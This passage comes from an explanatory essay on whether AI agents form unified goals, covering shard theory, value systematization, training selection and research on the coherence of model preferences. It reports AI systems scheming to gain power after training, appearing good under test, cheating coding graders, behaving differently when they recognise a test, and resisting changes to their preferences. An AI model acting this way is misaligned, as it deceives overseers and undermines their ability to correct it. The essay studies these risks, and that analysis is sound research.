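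Turner replies that shards themselves drive reflection. An AI that acts mainly on its diamond-shard will judge a proposed change to its values by whether the change leads to more diamonds, and will reject changes that lead to fewer. In the story, the AI comes to understand its own shards by learning to predict what it will observe, which requires predicting what it will do. For example, someone who doesn't know that the sight of pretzels makes them hungry will wrongly predict that they will walk past a bag. Turner thinks the pleasure of mocking people is vulnerable because it directly opposes other powerful shards and has little influence when the person reflects.

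This reply assumes that the diamond-shard is active during reflection. Suppose it usually bids 3 against 1 from a shard that favours understanding the world, so it wins 88% of the time under the two-exit formula. If the diamond-shard is only a fifth as active as usual when the agent thinks about its own values, and the other shard is fully active, the bids are 0.6 and 1, and the diamond-shard wins only 40% of the time. So a shard could control most of an agent's daily choices but lose the choice that determines the agent's future values.

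One reader expected motives connected with planning, such as doing science or seeking power, to have this advantage. An urge to eat ice cream on sight would have little influence, and the agent would plan around it as a quirk. Another reader suggested that trainers could treat reflection as one more context and reward the AI for concluding that it wants more diamonds. Turner agrees that the process may be sensitive to such details and that understanding it requires a mathematical theory of coalitions among values. Without one, shard theory can't predict which motives would survive reflection, even if we knew their strengths beforehand.

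### Simpler values

Richard Ngo describes another route in *Value systematization* (2023). An agent systematizes its values when it learns to represent them as special cases of simpler, broader values. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only because it usually makes people better off, and start lying whenever that seems useful. In an AI, curiosity and a liking for new tools might become a desire for power, while obedience and ordinary morality might become a desire to do what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

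Ngo thinks discussions of shards overlook the possibility that a negotiation among shards could leave some of them with almost no power, as happened to honesty in the example. This would be a much larger change than the handshake over diamonds, from which both shards gained.

However, Ngo expects a trade-off between simplicity and conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values. People systematize their moral views much more than their tastes in food. Early general AIs might systematize less than people do, because artificial networks are less limited in size and data than brains, which reduces the pressure to simplify. Training can also narrow values. An AI that values acquiring resources may end up valuing only money if money is the only resource in its training environments.

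A commenter asked why an agent that values three things would replace them with a fourth that summarizes them. The summary might speed up planning, the commenter argued, but a careful agent would keep checking its plans against the original three. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to settle conflicts. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may have no way to decide when to tell a painful truth, and a broader principle gives them one.

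The reply explains why an agent might want a rule for resolving conflicts, but the rule doesn't have to be simple. Another commenter compared moral judgment with chess, where experts' rules gain detail and exceptions as they improve. An agent could likewise learn that honesty outweighs kindness in some situations and not in others. A third reader pointed out that chess players all aim to win, while ethics may have no such single aim. Greater skill therefore doesn't by itself imply simpler values. Ngo acknowledges that the whole account is speculative.

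### Motives that training selects

Training could favour a single motive even if the agent never reflects. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, starts from the principle that a motive gains influence if it causes behaviour that gets it selected. A motive here is a computation that makes the agent more likely to take actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. Its influence is how much it changes the agent's action probabilities. For example, suppose the maze agent has a cheese weight of 3 and a corner weight of 1, and is at a junction where the two heuristics disagree. Removing the cheese heuristic lowers the probability of taking the cheese exit from 0.88 to 0.27, while removing the corner heuristic raises it only to 0.95.

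The post's main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests that its program passes, plus a score from a reward model, which is a network that rates answers. Suppose there are ten tests, one of them faulty, and the reward model gives up to 5 points. An agent that cares only about writing correct code will fail the faulty test, and it might earn 9 points for the tests and 3 from the reward model. Three other kinds of agent could earn all 15 points:

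| Kind of agent | Why it earns full reward | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It wants reward itself, or influence over how the AI behaves once in use | Keeps doing whatever training or selection favours |
| Schemer | It wants something it can get only after training, such as long-term power | Tries to gain power when it can |
| "Optimal kludge" | It has several motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, in the right proportions | Depends on its particular motives |

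Training can't select among these agents by reward, so the outcome depends on other factors, including which pattern has an early lead. The post describes a test that could tell some of them apart, in which developers credibly offer an agent high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants reward accepts, but one that wants influence after training refuses, because accepting would prompt the developers to retrain it.

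The main argument against kludges, agents made of many narrow motives, concerns unfamiliar tasks. Such an agent has no motive that fits a new task, but it may still know what would earn reward there. Training will then strengthen any general motive that makes it act on this knowledge. Similarly, a language model trained on a text learns both the text itself and general patterns that help predict it. Training strengthens the general patterns more overall because they also help with other texts. But they don't eliminate memories of specific texts, and one reader cited research suggesting that larger models memorize a greater proportion of their training documents.

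If developers use only a few kinds of reward function, an agent could still earn full reward with a kludge of motives, one for each function. Narrow heuristics also work faster than reasoning from a distant goal. And training rarely produces the behaviour that earns the most reward. Many models probably finish training without ever trying some forms of cheating that would have earned more, so they stay closer to the habits they learned from text.

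Developers also test models before releasing them and change the training if they dislike the results. This works against agents that openly chase reward, but it could favour schemers, which have a reason to look good in tests. The post acknowledges that its model will predict poorly if each step of training depends heavily on the motives already present. The maze agents whose preferences depended on the order of their training are a small example of this. The post also says little about reflection, which one reader expected to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AIs.

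### More varied training

The argument about unfamiliar tasks has a mathematical version in *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post from March 2026. Its toy model divides an agent's attempts at a task into two kinds. In one kind, the agent reasons about how to get reward. In the other, it relies on local skills, which work in that environment without any thought of reward. If p is the share of reward-seeking attempts, S is their average reward and L is the average reward of the rest, the agent earns

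pS + (1 − p)L.

When S is greater than L, training raises p. But reward-seeking and local skills both improve with practice. If reward-seeking is rare at first, local skills get almost all the practice and can catch up before p has risen much. In a single environment, reward-seeking becomes dominant only if it starts with an advantage that local skills are slow to overcome, or if the agent gets better at it extremely quickly.

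Training in more environments makes reward-seeking more likely to become dominant if it transfers between them better than local skills do. A simplified calculation shows that this effect can be small. Here p is the fraction of attempts that are reward-seeking, and S and L are the average rewards from reward-seeking and from local skills. If training follows the slope of the average reward, 1/p falls by about S − L per unit of training while p is small. If S − L is 0.5 for 100 units, until the local skills catch up, 1/p falls by 50. Reward-seeking that began at one attempt in 1,000 would then end at one in 950.

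With 19 environments and full transfer between them, 1/p falls by 950 in the same time, so one attempt in 50 is reward-seeking at the end. With a few more environments, reward-seeking takes over. If one attempt in 10,000 was reward-seeking at first, reward-seeking would need about 200 environments to take over, ten times as many. The post also finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and that the boundary is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

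Simulations with varied environments gave a similar result, as long as reward-seeking was more successful on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. These conditions may not hold. A reader objected that reasoning about reward could take a lot of computation and be useless to an agent that lacks the skill to do the task. In that case, further improving the skill might work better.

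The post lists several simplifications in its model. The model treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, represents the tendency to seek reward with a single number, and adds up the influences from different environments. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the agent when it does think about reward, and that the agent trains in all the environments at once instead of moving from easy ones to hard ones. The division into two kinds of attempt matters most for shard theory, because in shard theory several motives can combine in one decision. The model can show one kind of reasoning displacing another, but it can't represent a stable mixture within a single attempt.

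The post proposes testing the model by giving language models a slight tendency to reason about reward and then training them in different numbers of environments. Some real models have already begun to reason about reward during training, so the starting point is realistic. Such a language model's behavior after training is less clear because, as Ngo points out, "get high reward" has no obvious meaning when nobody is giving rewards. It might act as if it were still in training, or it might come to pursue something else.

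### More consistent preferences

There is some evidence that language models' preferences become more consistent as the models grow. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time and asked which it preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the results.

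The researchers then gave each outcome x an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y came as close as possible to

Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x leads y by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time. This formula fitted the choices of larger models better.

Larger models also had fewer preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions too, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Simple probes predicted the utilities from the models' internal activity, and were more accurate in larger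 models. Larger models were more averse to outcomes in which their preferences later changed, as we might expect of an agent that guards its values, although the researchers tested only what the models said they preferred.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge in language models, but the lack of cycles in a model's preferences doesn't show that it has one goal. Any system that gives each outcome a total score and picks the higher one will avoid cycles, whether the score comes from one objective or from 50 heuristics. Cycles appear when the heuristics' weights change from one comparison to the next. The results therefore suggest that large models use much the same weights across similar questions. A balance of heuristics could also keep its weights steady if its surroundings stayed constant.

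Changing the questions is a better test. Mazeika and colleagues used the utilities to calculate how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. GPT-4o seemed to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. A critic who reworded the question found much weaker preferences between nationalities. Mazeika has since agreed that the models have no single utility function, and has said that the exchange rates come much closer to one to one when the models reason before answering.

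*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reviews earlier work that found similar instability. Models' answers to questionnaires about values and personality changed with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions or the format of the answers. Researchers adopted forced choices between two options partly to avoid these problems. But a narrower question can produce consistent answers because it removes the variation in context that would have revealed a conflict.

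A model's stated preferences may also have little effect on its behaviour. Zhou (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, promised models outcomes they had ranked highly in exchange for better work. For every model and task in the study, the work was no better than when the promised outcome was one the model disliked or when there was no promise at all. This shows that a consistent ranking in one setting may not predict what a model works for in another. It doesn't prove that the models lack goals, because they may not have believed the promises or may already have been doing their best.

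Researchers can avoid relying on promises by giving models real choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) has models choose between real tasks. It also cites Yamin and colleagues, who compared models' choices with their stated preferences and found only moderate internal coherence.

### Mistakes that vary

If a model consistently pursued one wrong goal, it should keep making the same mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much models' mistakes varied when they attempted the same task many times. They divided the error into two parts:

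error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average response, and variance measures how much individual responses differ from that average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an incoherence of 0.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and models from the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 responses to each question. In every setting, the models were more incoherent on questions that made them reason longer or take more actions. When asked one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

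The effect of model size was less consistent. As Qwen3 models grew, their incoherence fell on easy questions, while on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

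A model can appear more incoherent because it has improved, even if its behaviour is no more erratic. Suppose a model's programs pass a test on 90% of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average error is 0.10, bias² is 0.01 and variance is 0.09, so incoherence, which is variance's share of the total, is 90%. If the programs pass on only 10% of attempts, incoherence is 10%. For a single pass-or-fail test, incoherence equals the success rate.

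The result for long reasoning is harder to dismiss in this way. Hägele and colleagues split each model's attempts at the same question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although the two groups succeeded about as often. Something about longer attempts therefore makes the outcome less predictable, even on the same question.

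Hägele and colleagues didn't test why this happens, but point out that variance usually builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. Suppose each step of a task adds an independent random deviation with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 steps, the typical deviation is 10. If the agent also corrects a tenth of its current deviation at each step, the typical deviation levels off at about 2.3, however long the task is. This correction is a restoring force, and the results suggest that the models' own corrections were too weak to keep their errors from building up. Averaging several answers also reduces variance, but an agent can't average actions it has already taken.

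Much stronger models have appeared since this study, and they may correct themselves better. The study also used tasks with known right answers and rewards that the researchers thought were well specified. If developers reward the wrong thing, Hägele and colleagues expect consistent errors to become more important as models improve. Random errors are weak evidence about heuristics in any case. The maze agent that went to the corner whenever the cheese was far away made repeatable mistakes, and a model with a separate motive for each context could behave very predictably in all of them. Researchers have to compare a model's behaviour in different contexts to find such motives.

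### Good behaviour in only some contexts

In 2025, Anthropic researchers studied a model that tried to cheat its graders in coding tasks but behaved well in chat. The post on behavioral selection cites it as an example of a motive that depends on context. The researchers would have seen a consistently well-behaved assistant if they had tested it only in chat, and might have concluded that it always tried to cheat if they had tested it only on coding.

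Claude 3 Opus is a more ambiguous case. According to the post, it rarely schemes, but it has done so for the sake of animal welfare in some contexts and long-term harmlessness in others. It may have different goals in these contexts, or it may care about both goals in both contexts, with the situation determining which one affects its behaviour. The second possibility is closer to a single utility function with two terms. Researchers could test which is true by making the goals conflict and checking whether the model weighs them the same way in different settings.

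Such comparisons become harder if a model recognizes tests. Developers can cause this by training a model on tasks that closely resemble their tests. The post on behavioral selection gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a likely example. A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently, but the suspicion is part of the context and could activate the same heuristics in a coding test, a chat and a simulated office. The model's values might then look more unified than they are.

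Researchers could look separately at the runs in which the model showed no suspicion, but these might be rare. If a model suspected a test in 95% of 1,000 runs, only 50 would be left. Those runs might also differ from the rest in other ways, such as by having simpler tasks. To learn how a model behaves without this suspicion, researchers would need evidence from ordinary use or from tests the model doesn't recognize as tests.
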